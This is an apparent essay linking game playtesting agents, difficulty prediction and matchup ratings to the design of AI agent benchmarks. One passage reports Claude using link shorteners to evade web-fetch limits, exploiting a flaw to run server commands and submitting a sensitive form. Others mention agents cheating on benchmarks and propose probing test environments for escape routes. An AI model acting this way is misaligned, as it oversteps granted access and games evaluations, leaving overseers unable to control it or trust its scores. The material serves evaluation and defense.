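Electronic Arts gave the learning agents two narrow jobs that were hard to script: flying helicopters and moving in zero gravity. AutoPlayers, the scripted bots, did the rest. A scripted bot runs to the helicopter and gets into the pilot's seat, and then the learned model takes over the controls. The aim was to check that helicopters could reach every intended place without getting stuck. The agents earned rewards for staying near the line from one waypoint to the next, which helps to produce a reliable pilot. It would also discourage an agent from leaving that line to look for holes in the map, so this was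 more a test of access than a search for exploits.

To prepare for training in the full game, the team first built a simple imitation of the task in another game engine, then a stripped-down test range in the game's own engine. In *Battlefield 2042*, a multiplayer game, they could train 250 agents at once on five servers. In *Dead Space*, a single-player game, they could train seven. Running the game faster than normal would have helped, but parked helicopters fell through the ground when they tried it. They also tried an algorithm that learns from fewer samples, but rejected it because its results were less stable. Gillberg and colleagues don't report the total training time or cost, or the number of bugs found, so it is hard to judge whether the results justified the effort.

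The developers also kept changing how helicopters flew, and nobody had time to keep rewriting the scripts. This was one reason to use learning, but trained pilots also become outdated when the game changes. Gillberg and colleagues call it almost certain that a model trained early in development will need retraining, possibly with new rewards or inputs. They advise other studios to train on a stable copy of the game and bring in updates only once training works.

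Scripts remained better when a tester wanted close control, for example to send a bot to defend a particular point. They are also easier to understand. If a bug makes a learning agent get stuck, developers may not be able to tell why, which makes the bug hard to fix. Gillberg and colleagues recommend building the scripted system first and adding learning only where scripts fall short.

EA has since made retraining faster, at least for characters that players meet in the game. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) wanted to let developers start training at the end of one day and have a new agent the next. They cut training for a goalkeeper in the football game *EA Sports FC 25* from as much as four days to about 12 hours. Training soldiers' movement in *Battlefield 6*, where 240 agents could train together without graphics, took about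 two hours. When players discover a weakness that lets them score, the team can retrain the goalkeeper in two to four hours, although repeated corrections increase the risk that the model loses earlier skills. Testing has different requirements, so these figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest that daily changes to a game no longer rule out learning agents.

### Testers that can read

A goal-seeking agent from EA's early studies could not have noticed a game character giving wrong directions. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) similarly criticizes reinforcement learning testers for often focusing on short-term rewards and not understanding tasks and items. The researchers instead built a tester on a language model, ran it on two commercial online games, and gave the same tasks to three professional testers for comparison.

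Riot Games, the studio behind *League of Legends*, published a paper on its own playtesting agent, Buddy, in November 2026. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes how Buddy connects an ordinary language model to an unreleased role-playing game without further training. Buddy reads the state of the game, issues commands such as "talk to this character", and can take a screenshot when it needs one. Told only to win the game, it finished the main story. The median run cost $0.69 with OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna model and $13.60 with GPT-6 Astra. These runs left out combat by making the player invincible.

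To measure bug-finding, Maniar and Banatt prepared 48 quests in two versions, one clean and one with a planted bug. The bugs ranged from quest items in unreachable places to an item that dropped 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. Buddy could not see the source code, but a separate model that could see it checked each report. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs, and Astra also found 11 that nobody had planted. None of Astra's reports was judged false, though one remained undecided.

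Buddy still misses about a third of the planted bugs. It moves by specifying a destination, and the game's own navigation system walks it there, so it would probably miss many of the holes that EA's agents found by pushing against walls.

Riot's system also partly solves the cost problem. After a successful run, a coding agent turns the record of it into a script, then tests and repairs the script until it completes the same objective. The studio can run the script on later versions of the game to check that the same route still works, without paying for a language model. One script finishes the whole game in 7.6 minutes.

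### Searching a test environment

Goal-seeking and novelty-seeking agents find different faults. An agent rewarded for reaching a goal will learn to use a hole in the map if it offers a shorter route. It gains nothing from a hole on the far side of the map, so it may pass through that one only by accident, early in training. An agent rewarded for novelty will try both holes, but it can't identify which would earn a player money, points or a win.

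*Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) compared agents that headed efficiently for a target with agents that explored on the way. The exploring agents passed through a "ghost wall", which looks solid but isn't, many more times. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes Wuji, a system that balances progress in the game against exploration and found three new bugs in commercial combat games. Wuji recognised bugs with four automatic checks based on 1,349 real bugs, and without such checks an agent can trigger a bug without anyone learning of it.

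For AI evaluations, searching for score means letting an agent try to pass however it can. BenchJack attacks benchmarks this way, and the method suits finding faults like the replaceable tests in SWE-Lancer, where cheating raises the score immediately. Searching for coverage would mean rewarding an agent for reaching parts of the test environment that no earlier attempt had reached, whether or not they helped with the task. There appears to be no published example of this on an agent benchmark, so the right-hand column of the table is a proposal.

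| Fault in a game map | How the testers noticed it | Possible counterpart in an agent test |
|---|---|---|
| A wall that isn't solid | Agents took a shortcut to the goal | A file the agent can edit to pass without doing the task |
| A place where characters get stuck | Many attempts ended at the same spot | A task that no agent can finish |
| A slope that makes the lift unnecessary | The route between two points was wrong | A correct result that the agent copied from a leaked answer |
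| An opening into a closed area | Recorded paths crossed a boundary | A network connection to an outside computer |

Deciding what counts as new would be the hard part. On a map, 5 metres is a sensible distance, but a computer has no such natural measure, and an agent could collect novelty rewards indefinitely by creating files with different names. An evaluator would need coarser categories, such as which folders the agent can write to, which computers it can contact and which passwords or access tokens it holds. The evaluator would then mark some of these as out of bounds and save the commands from any attempt that reached them. A language model could do the searching, as Buddy does, and each exploit it found could become a short script to run again whenever the environment changed. This would help make the environment harder to exploit, but the tasks could still be a poor measure of ability.

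Anthropic already asks for something close to this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which models under test had reached real computer systems. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on the test environment's configuration as its only barrier. It now asks outside organisations that run security tests on its unreleased models to first have the model look for a way out of the environment, under close supervision. A stuck game character stands still until time runs out, but an agent that can't complete a task often looks for other ways to do it, so the organisations should also confirm that each task is solvable.

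The comparison with a game map fits some agent failures better than others. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it should not have. Some resemble holes in a map. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool, much as EA's agents climbed the slope beside the lift, and it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In another kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The website was built to accept forms, so there was no hole to find. A coverage search would have listed the form as one more reachable place, and would have raised an alarm only if somebody had already marked it off limits.

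A character who leaves a game map does no harm, but an agent that leaves a test environment may be acting on somebody else's computer. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of its cases to be minimal, but it cut off web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Evaluators who want to search for gaps in a test environment therefore have to do it offline, ideally with a second sealed environment around the first. This is safe, but it can't reveal faults that depend on how real websites respond.

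## The Sims Mobile and Candy Crush: simulated players that predict difficulty

A level with no holes in its map can still fail because people find it too hard, too easy or not worth the trouble. Studios want to know before release how often people will pass a level, and whether each reward or choice makes a difference. Simulated players can help with both questions, but each question needs a different kind of player. One that always takes the route that takes the least effort will expose a reward that isn't worth earning. To predict difficulty, a studio needs a simulated player that does worse on the levels people find harder.

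### The cheapest route through The Sims Mobile

In *The Sims Mobile*, a phone game from Electronic Arts, players guide characters called Sims through careers, hobbies and relationships. Each action takes time and uses resources, and a Sim must wait before repeating it. Players advance by completing events, which means performing enough actions before time runs out.

*Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents* (de Mesentier Silva, Borovikov and colleagues, 2018) describes a first attempt to have a program play The Sims Mobile before its release. This was far too slow because the program had to go through menus and wait for every animation to finish or for a busy Sim to become free. The researchers also had to rewrite the program for each new version of the game. They therefore wrote their own version of the rules without graphics, using the same files that designers edited to tune the game. It carried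 out about a thousand actions a second, roughly a thousand times as many as the real game, and they only had to rebuild the parts of the game they needed for each question.

Their player used A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path to a goal. A* explores possible sequences of actions and keeps extending the one with the shortest total distance, counting the distance covered and the estimated distance left. For each question the designers asked, the researchers wrote a new formula for estimating the distance left. This was the delicate part, because a small change in the formula's weights could produce a different strategy. They let the agent examine up to 2,000 game states before each action, so it could miss the best action but never took more than a second to decide.

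One test compared how much work each kind of relationship took. Two Sims can pursue friendship, romance or rivalry, each with five events to complete in order. Across 1,000 simulated games, the agent needed three or four actions for each friendship or rivalry event, but thirteen for the second romance event. The designers found that this event required about twice as much experience as the second event of the other relationships, and changed it.

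The agent also exposed a fault that nobody had asked it to look for. In the barista career, it usually worked through each event to the end, but in one event it took a few actions and then let the time run out. That event gave rewards in steps, and reaching the second step took at least twice as many actions as reaching the first, for the same reward. The game team traced this to a mistake in the settings and fixed it. A human tester might well have missed the problem by playing to the end, as players seem expected to do.

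Another experiment, similar to restricted play, compared the agent's progress with and without special career objects. The objects cut the number of actions by 26% in the culinary career and 20% in the fashion career, but only 5% in the barista career. The designers then made the objects more powerful and easier to get.

The figures did not measure what players would enjoy. Between two versions of the game, the barista career went from 82 actions in 2 sessions to 381 actions in 24 sessions, while the average wait between sessions fell from six hours to about 45 minutes. The later version gave players more reason to keep checking their phones, and the designers had to decide whether they wanted that. The agent played close to perfectly, so its action counts are close to the minimum needed to reach a goal, and people who overlook a good action will need more.

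The same search could be useful for agent benchmarks that award partial credit. An evaluator could look for the easiest way to earn each portion of the score, then check whether that portion reflects progress on the task. An evaluator who did this for the original ComtradeBench might have found that an empty file could earn most of the credit.

### Copying human players at King

King, the studio behind *Candy Crush Saga*, wanted to predict how often people would pass its new levels. Players swap neighbouring candies on a nine-by-nine board to line up three or more of the same colour, and must meet the level's goals within a set number of moves. Random new candies replace the cleared ones. King measures a level's difficulty by its success rate, the number of wins divided by the number of attempts.

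King tried three kinds of simulated player in turn, according to Anghileri's 2018 thesis, *Improving Automatic Playtesting through Gameplay Simulation with Player Modeling Techniques*, written at the company. The first used Monte Carlo tree search. The second was a neural network trained to copy the tree search's moves. It was much faster and predicted human success rates about as well. The third was a similar network trained on real players' moves, and its predictions had a lower error than the tree search's. The gain probably came from the human moves, since copying the tree search had not improved the predictions.

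The network takes as input a description of the board in more than 100 layers, each a grid of yes-or-no values for what is on each square (Asadi, 2019, *AI & Automation at King*). It outputs a probability for each of the 144 possible swaps of neighbouring squares. Training adjusts the network to make the swaps that people chose more probable. The trained network then plays a new level many times, and the program records how often it wins.

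King's researchers fit a line relating the agent's success rate to the human success rate on levels that people have already played. They then use that line to predict the human rate on a new level from the agent's rate. The two rates do not have to be equal, so an agent that wins half as often as people do is still useful, provided that its success rate is lowest on the levels where theirs is lowest.

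*Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning* (Gudmundsson et al., 2018) describes King's method. According to the paper's conclusion, quoted in the blog post *Playtesting Candycrush* (2022), human testing had taken seven days for each batch of 15 levels, and the network could estimate a level's difficulty in less than a minute. By the time the paper was published, King had used the network on more than 1,000 new levels for over a year, with stable accuracy. This is the company's own account, and the blog post describes the paper as vague about how closely the two success rates matched.

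A single network trained on all players' moves imitates an average player. Anghileri divided players into six groups according to how their success rates varied across levels, and trained a separate network for each group. This reduced the average prediction error by 13% compared with the single network. Giving a single network information about the player's record had the same effect.

### Why the strongest player is a poor guide

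Suppose a perfect player wins 90% of attempts at each of two Candy Crush levels, and loses the rest because the random candies fall badly. In one level the best swaps are obvious, and in the other they are in a corner of the board and easy to miss. People will lose the second level much more often, although the perfect player does equally well on both.

Candy Crush offers about ten legal swaps per turn on a crowded, animated board. Anghileri points out that even the best players don't always see the best swap, and that some people play to relax and don't look for it. An agent meant to predict players' results has to make the same sort of mistakes. According to the trade site WN Hub, King still designs its testing bot to emulate people rather than beat them, and the bot can now adjust a level to meet the designers' criteria before they review it.

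However, a weaker simulated player doesn't necessarily predict difficulty better. Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players*, used learning agents to predict how 95,266 people did on 168 levels of *Angry Birds Dream Blast*, a similar puzzle game. The agents had no examples of human play to learn from, yet their pass rates put the levels in much the same order as the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order.

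The agents were least useful on the hardest levels. They never passed three of the five levels that people passed least often, and they passed the other two in fewer than 1% of attempts. If an agent fails every attempt at two levels, its results can't show which is harder. When Roohi and colleagues added tree search to the learned agent, it passed 15% to 60% of its attempts at each of the five. The stronger agent and a better choice of statistics from its games cut the typical error in the predicted human pass rate from about 14 percentage points to 12.

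Some of those statistics came only from the learning agent's best runs. The number of moves it had left after winning predicted human pass rates best when the researchers counted only the top 15% of runs, perhaps because in its worst runs the agent wasted moves in ways that people don't. The agent's own pass rate was a better predictor when they counted every run. So a stronger player sometimes predicts difficulty better, but studios can only tell whether it does by comparing its results with those of people.

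### Players of graded skill

A designer may also want to know how a game changes as players improve. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Simulation-based Strategy Analysis*, Zook, Harrison and Riedl made weak, moderate and strong players from one tree-search program by changing how many continuations it could try before each move. In their simplified version of Scrabble, the three players could try 50, 650 and 1,250. They ran 100 games for each pairing of skill levels.

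Scrabble passed the test, since stronger players consistently beat weaker ones and going first gave no advantage. Zook and colleagues then tried Cardonomicon, a card game they had designed, and found that going second was a large disadvantage at every skill level. Strong players also used three cards that could survive many attacks but did little damage much more often than weak players did, so a designer who watched only weak players would have underrated those cards.

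The method varies how thoroughly a player considers its options but no other part of skill, so even the weak Scrabble player can use every word in the dictionary. More computation also made little difference at high skill levels. The researchers first planned a strong player with 2,500 continuations and a moderate one with half as many, but the two played almost equally well.

Evaluators could simulate players of different skill levels by giving one model different limits on steps or reasoning. That would have the same weakness, because a strong model under tight limits still has knowledge that a weak model lacks. A set of models ranging from old and small to new and large would give a more realistic range of ability.

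### Which tasks separate strong agents from weak ones

A task helps measure ability if stronger agents pass it more often than weaker ones. You can't tell this from the overall pass rate, which also depends on who attempted the task. Roohi and colleagues had to account for who was playing each level of their game, because players who get stuck often quit, which changes the mix of players at later levels.

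Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together. In its two-parameter form, the probability that an agent passes a task is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the task's discrimination. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) explains that a task with high discrimination has a steep curve, so agents just below its difficulty mostly fail and agents just above it mostly pass. With low discrimination, agents of every ability do about equally well. A program finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit a table of which agents passed which tasks.

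The following example uses invented values for three agents with abilities of −1, 0 and 1.

| Task | a | b | Weak agent | Middling agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the airline's refund rules | 2 | 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Save a script in a folder that the task doesn't name | 0.2 | 0 | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Rebuild the whole booking system | 2 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rebook a flight, where the verifier rejects a clever but valid solution | −1 | 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |

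For the strong agent on the refund task, a(θ − b) is 2, and 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) is 0.88. The refund task separates the agents well, while the script task hardly separates them because passing it is mostly luck. Both tasks average a 50% pass rate, so an evaluator who looked only at averages would consider them equally good.

The rebooking task also has the same average, but weaker agents score higher on it. A negative value of a is a reason to inspect the verifier, which may be rejecting answers that only strong agents find. τ²-bench's verifier did this when Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The booking system task separates these three agents no better than the script task does, but it could become useful once agents with an ability of around 4 exist.

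A task with high discrimination may still test the wrong ability, because stronger agents may also be better at cheating. In the SWE-bench Pro audit by Luo and colleagues, Fable 5 cheated far more often than the earlier Opus 4.7. If only strong agents can find a task's exploit, pass rates will rise with ability just as they would on a good task. An exploit that any agent can use will make the task look easy and uninformative. Evaluators can use item response theory to decide which tasks to inspect or drop, but they still need to search for exploits.

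### What researchers have measured

Most published estimates of discrimination come from question-and-answer tests. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. Difficulty ranged from −2.06 to 5.67. At the median discrimination of 1.49, an AI model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has an 82% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit below has an 18% chance. Discrimination ranged from zero, where ability makes no difference, to 5, the highest value the researchers allowed.

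*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 benchmarks from the results of 12 models, and published the estimates for others to use.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work for agent benchmarks on predicting how hard a new task will be before any agent has tried it. It covers four sets of coding tasks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which asks agents to make programs run faster. Running an agent on all of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so a designer who could predict difficulty would save money on every draft.

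They first estimated the difficulty of existing tasks from public records of which agents had passed them. They then used a language model to describe each task in numbers, based on its instructions, the surrounding code, the reference solution and the tests. Finally, they fitted a formula that predicts difficulty from those numbers. Each score in the table is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen pass a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5.

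| Benchmark | Using only each agent's average pass rate | Using predicted difficulty | Using difficulty fitted to the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The last column is an upper limit because that method was fitted to the same results it predicted. It still suggests that mostly the same coding tasks are hard for different agents, since one number per agent and one per task account for most of the pattern. Predictions from the task's contents are useful but much less accurate, and they were worse still for a benchmark that was not used to fit the formula. In that test, the best version scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro. Ge and colleagues recommend treating such predictions as a coarse first estimate and refining them once some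 agents have tried the tasks.

They also split an agent's ability into one number for the language model and another for the harness, and added the two. When predicting the results of new combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified, this method scored 0.930, close to the upper limit of 0.949. It can't handle a model or harness missing from the records, and adding the numbers may stop working as companies train models for particular harnesses.

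With these estimates, an evaluator can test a new agent on fewer tasks. After each result, the program updates its estimate of the agent's ability and chooses the task that the agent's predicted chance of passing is closest to 50%, which avoids tasks the agent will almost certainly pass or fail. In a trial with 30 combinations of model and harness, the starting estimate was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, choosing at random was as accurate as choosing this way. Each exploitable task has more influence on the score in a short test, so the tasks need more careful checking.

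Ge and colleagues used the simpler one-parameter model, which assumes that all tasks discriminate equally well, so it would not distinguish the refund task from the script task in the example above. No one appears to have published discrimination values for an agent benchmark's tasks, but the public records that Ge and colleagues used would be a good starting point for estimating them.

Another assumption to check is that an agent's results on different tasks are independent once the model accounts for its ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this may not hold for some AI benchmarks. Coding tasks from the same project are a risk, because an agent that finds one reference solution in the project's history will probably find the next one there too.

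### When people and AI agents find different tasks hard

People and AI agents may struggle with different things. If so, a simulated player may mislead a game studio about what people find hard, and benchmark designers who rely on their own sense of difficulty may misjudge which tasks are hard for AI agents.

Evidence from games suggests that the two orderings are similar but not the same. The correlation of 0.80 in *Angry Birds Dream Blast* is high, but many levels could still be out of order, and the result comes from one game. Ge and colleagues cite only one comparable result for AI benchmarks. *Bridge* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it, so each doubling of human time adds about the same amount of difficulty. This is a trend across many tasks, and individual tasks can fall far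 from it. Completion time also differs from pass rate, because a task can take people a long time without being difficult for them.

An evaluator who just wants to rank AI agents can accept these differences, since they only need to know which tasks are hard for agents. The differences matter more when a score is supposed to show that an agent can do work that would take a person a day. That claim requires results from people on the same tasks, which is one reason the environments in the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 were tested on people.

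The tasks whose difficulty differs most between people and agents may also be the best ones to check for faults. If a task takes an expert several hours but weak agents pass it easily, the answer may have leaked or the verifier may be too lenient. If people finish a task in minutes but no agent passes, the harness may lack something the agent needs, though the agents may also have a real weakness. No evaluator seems to have used this comparison systematically to look for exploits. It would probably have flagged the τ-bench tasks built on forbidden requests, which a null agent passes even though a person has to do some reading to solve them.

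## Matchup tables: from balancing characters to ranking AI systems

How often a player passes a puzzle level depends on the player and the level. In a competitive game, how often a player wins also depends on the opponent, so designers record a win rate for every pairing, as in the CaST table for the runner, grabber and thief. Designers who know what the table should look like can change the game until the results match. Evaluators instead start with a table of results between AI systems, or between AI systems and tasks, and want to turn it into a ranking.

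### Changing a game to fit its table

Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues (2020), in *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games*, automated the designer's side of this. The designer draws a diagram with a point for each strategy or character and an arrow from each one to those it should beat, labelled with how strongly it should beat them. A program then picks values for the game's adjustable numbers, such as a character's health or speed. It sets up an agent to play each strategy, has the agents play many matches, and measures how far the results are from the diagram:

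d = (1/n) Σ (g_ij − t_ij)²

Here g_ij is the measured result of strategy i against strategy j, t_ij is the designer's target, and n is the number of results compared. Because the differences are squared, one matchup that is 20 points off counts as much as four that are 10 points off. An optimiser uses all the settings tried so far and their distances to choose a promising new setting, and repeats this until the distance is small enough or time runs out.

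As a check, the researchers gave the program a version of rock-paper-scissors with three unknown payoffs. It found the values to within 1% in 180 tries. It needed 160 for a variant with a weaker rock.

The researchers also built a small fighting game, Workshop Warfare, which was harder because the program could change win rates only by adjusting 16 numbers that defined the robots. Torch Bot has a short-range flame, Nail Bot fires nails in four directions, and Saw Bot hurts anything next to it. Tree-search players controlled the robots and played 50 games to measure each matchup. The target in one experiment was for all matchups to be even. In the other, it was for each robot to win 70% of its games against one rival and 30% against the other.

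| Matchup | Even target | Result | Cyclic target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw against Torch | 50% | 50% | 70% | 68% |
| Saw against Nail | 50% | 64% | 30% | 36% |
| Torch against Nail | 50% | 52% | 70% | 69% |

The errors total 16 points for the even target, which the researchers considered unsatisfactory, and 9 points for the cyclic one, which they accepted. Each experiment tried 260 settings and took about 96 hours on ordinary computers, including one stretch of 40 hours without improvement.

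These figures are less precise than they look. Over 50 games, the result for an even matchup will often be off by seven points by chance. Picking the best of 260 such measurements also favours those that fit the targets partly by luck, so new matches would probably fit less well.

The optimiser also produced settings no designer had asked for. In the even version, one or two hits destroy any robot, so fights are short. Saw Bot's special attack lasts six time steps and is ready again after three, which makes it almost permanent. The target covered only win rates, so the optimiser incurred no penalty for these settings. This resembles reward hacking, except that the program exploiting the score was designing the game rather than playing it.

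*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for an AI evaluation, although people chose the rule changes. On its platform, language models play games against each other, including Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who kill someone each night. By day, all the survivors argue about whom to vote out. One villager, the Seer, learns a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect a player from being killed.

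In early tests, the villagers had a degenerate strategy. The Seer announced their role immediately and the Doctor protected them every night, which left the werewolves little chance to deceive anyone. The researchers tried four sets of rules, running 500 games of each with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as all eight players. The villagers won 73.4% of games under the standard rules and 72.4% when Doctors could not protect themselves. Their win rate fell to 60.6% when tied votes no longer eliminated anyone and the speaking and voting order stayed fixed, and to 56.7% when the order rotated and the Doctor could not protect the same player two nights in a row.

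Only the ban on repeated protection directly blocks the Seer and Doctor's strategy, and it was introduced with the smallest of the later drops. The figures of 60.6% and 56.7% each have a margin of error of about four points, so their ranges overlap. The results show that the game became more even, but the researchers would have to count how often players still used the strategy to show that it had disappeared.

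An evaluator could try full autobalancing on a benchmark by drawing up a target table of scores, with agents as rows and tasks as columns, and letting an optimiser adjust time limits or the amount of detail in the instructions to match it. In the target table, null agents would score zero and stronger agents would beat weaker ones. There appears to be no published example of this. The main danger would be that the optimiser makes the benchmark confirm a ranking the evaluator already believed.

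### Why averages mislead

In both the cyclic and even versions of Workshop Warfare, each robot should win half its games on average, so a designer who looked only at overall win rates could not tell the two versions apart. Using averages to rank the players causes a worse problem.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows this with three agents. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in about 99% of games. The paper converts each win rate p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so an even matchup is 0, a 99% win rate is 4.6 and a 1% win rate is −4.6. The table also includes an identical copy of C.

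| | A | B | C | Copy of C | Average without the copy | Average with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | −1.15 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.15 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Without the copy, all three agents have the same average win rate, which is right because none is better than the others. With the copy, A faces two opponents that beat it and B faces two that it beats. A's average falls from 50% to 34%, and B's rises to 66%, although no agent has changed. A developer could therefore raise a model's ranking by entering many versions of an opponent that it beats.

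Most leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess, or the closely related Bradley–Terry model. Each player gets one number, r, and the predicted chance that player i beats player j is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) / 400)).

In Elo, a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. One rating per player can't describe a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts even matches for pairings that are almost completely one-sided.

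Cycles also occur between real programs. In data that Balduzzi and colleagues examined, one version of the Go program AlphaGo (A) beat another (B) in 70% of games. B beat a rival program, Zen, in every game, and Zen beat A in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matchups. An extension of Elo that gives each player two more numbers to describe cyclic strengths predicted all three winners correctly.

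In a chess example from *CHSM8* (2026), one of the paper's models was rated 1890 in games against a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, while a model called Otter was rated 2021. Yet the lower-rated model scored 56.1% against Otter in direct matches. The engine was set to a strength of 2000, so these results also form a cycle in which the model beats Otter, Otter narrowly beats the engine, and the engine beats the model. Ranking the two models by their results against the engine would have predicted the wrong winner of a match between them.

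Poker on Game Arena shows how much an average can depend on weak opponents. Grok 4 had the third-highest average winnings of ten models but came out ahead in only three of its nine pairings. Its high average came from large wins in a few pairings, including one against GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches. More models like GPT-5 mini would have raised that average further. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview, two places above it, in 65% of their matches.

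### How Nash averaging deals with copies

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a rating method called Nash averaging, which gives each opponent a weight instead of counting them all equally. The weights come from an imaginary game that uses the table of results as its payoffs.

Call the table of log-odds M. It is antisymmetric, meaning that the entry for i against j is always the negative of the entry for j against i, because one agent's win is the other's loss. Two people each choose an agent to play for them, and either may choose at random with whatever probabilities they like. If the first person uses probabilities p and the second uses q, the first person's expected payoff is

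pᵀMq = Σ p_i M_ij q_j.

In this game, p is an equilibrium strategy if the other player can at best break even against it. Always choosing A is not an equilibrium strategy, because the other player would win by choosing C. When there is only one C, the only equilibrium strategy is to choose each agent a third of the time.

With the copy there are many safe strategies, because the third that belonged to C can go to either copy in any proportion. Nash averaging takes the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is the most evenly spread one. For a table like this there is always exactly one. Here it gives A and B a weight of 1/3 each and the two copies of C a weight of 1/6 each. Calling these weights p*, each agent's rating is its weighted average result:

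n_i = Σ_j M_ij p*_j, or n = Mp*.

For A, this comes to (0 × 1/3) + (4.6 × 1/3) − (4.6 × 1/6) − (4.6 × 1/6) = 0. The two copies together count as much as C did alone, so all the ratings stay at zero, as they would with a thousand copies.

If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the other agents' ratings depend only on their results against it. In the CaST table, for example, the overpowered ship wins nine games in ten against each of the other three strategies. All three would get a rating of −2.2, the log-odds of winning one game in ten, regardless of their results against each other.

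### When the opponents are tasks

Most agent benchmarks have tasks instead of opponents, but some of those tasks can also be near-copies of each other. Balduzzi and colleagues handle this with a game where one player chooses agents to raise the scores and the other chooses tasks to lower them. An agent's rating is its average score over the tasks, weighted by how often the second player chooses each one.

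This example uses invented pass rates for two agents. The benchmark starts with one programming task and one customer service task, then the evaluator adds three copies of the programming task.

| | Login bug | Refund rules | Average over 2 tasks | Average over 5 tasks | Nash average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 90% | 30% | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| Agent Y | 40% | 80% | 60% | 48% | 60% |

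The equilibrium gives half the weight to the login bug and half to the refund rules. When there are four versions of the login bug, it divides the login bug's half among them, and neither agent's rating changes. But the ordinary average now puts X 30 points ahead, only because the evaluator collected more tasks of the kind X is good at.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 players on 54 Atari video games, with the scores for each game rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Most of the players were learning programs, but one was a human and another chose actions at random. The human tied with the best programs under this method. The researchers concluded that programs had seemed better than people partly because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. This conclusion concerns construct validity and applies to the programs of 2018.

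### Rating language models by equilibrium

Redundant tasks are especially likely when anyone can submit them. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers, so a model's Elo rating depends on which prompts are popular.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, one (the "king") chooses a model, and one (the "rebel") chooses a challenger. The king scores between −1 and 1, depending on whose answer a judge prefers and by how much, and the rebel normally gets the negative of that score. The prompt player's score is the size of the judge's preference, so it gains from prompts that separate the models rather than prompts that are hard for all of them.

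Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of 17 models eight times on each of 500 prompts. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen far after 250 copies, but it still ranked first under the equilibrium rating after 500 copies.

This shows that the rating resists copies, but it doesn't show that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model. The judge may have favoured its own answers, and Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the ranking as an objective assessment. The guarantee covers only exact copies. When Liu and colleagues added prompts that were similar but not identical, the rankings got gradually worse.

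With three players, choosing the equilibrium with the most entropy no longer solves the problem of duplicate options. Suppose a player has two options, and one is copied until it appears nine times. Ordinary entropy is greatest when all ten entries have equal weight, which gives the copied option 90% of the total and distorts the search for an equilibrium from the start. Liu and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with a measure that compares the results of each option and treats options with identical results as one.

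They also simulated developers who keep releasing whichever model would get the highest rating. With Elo, the models became specialists in the skill that the initial prompts happened to test most. With equilibrium ratings, the models improved across many skills. The simulation represents each model and prompt as a short list of numbers, so it can't predict how real companies would behave, but it shows how a skewed set of tasks could affect the models as well as their ranking.

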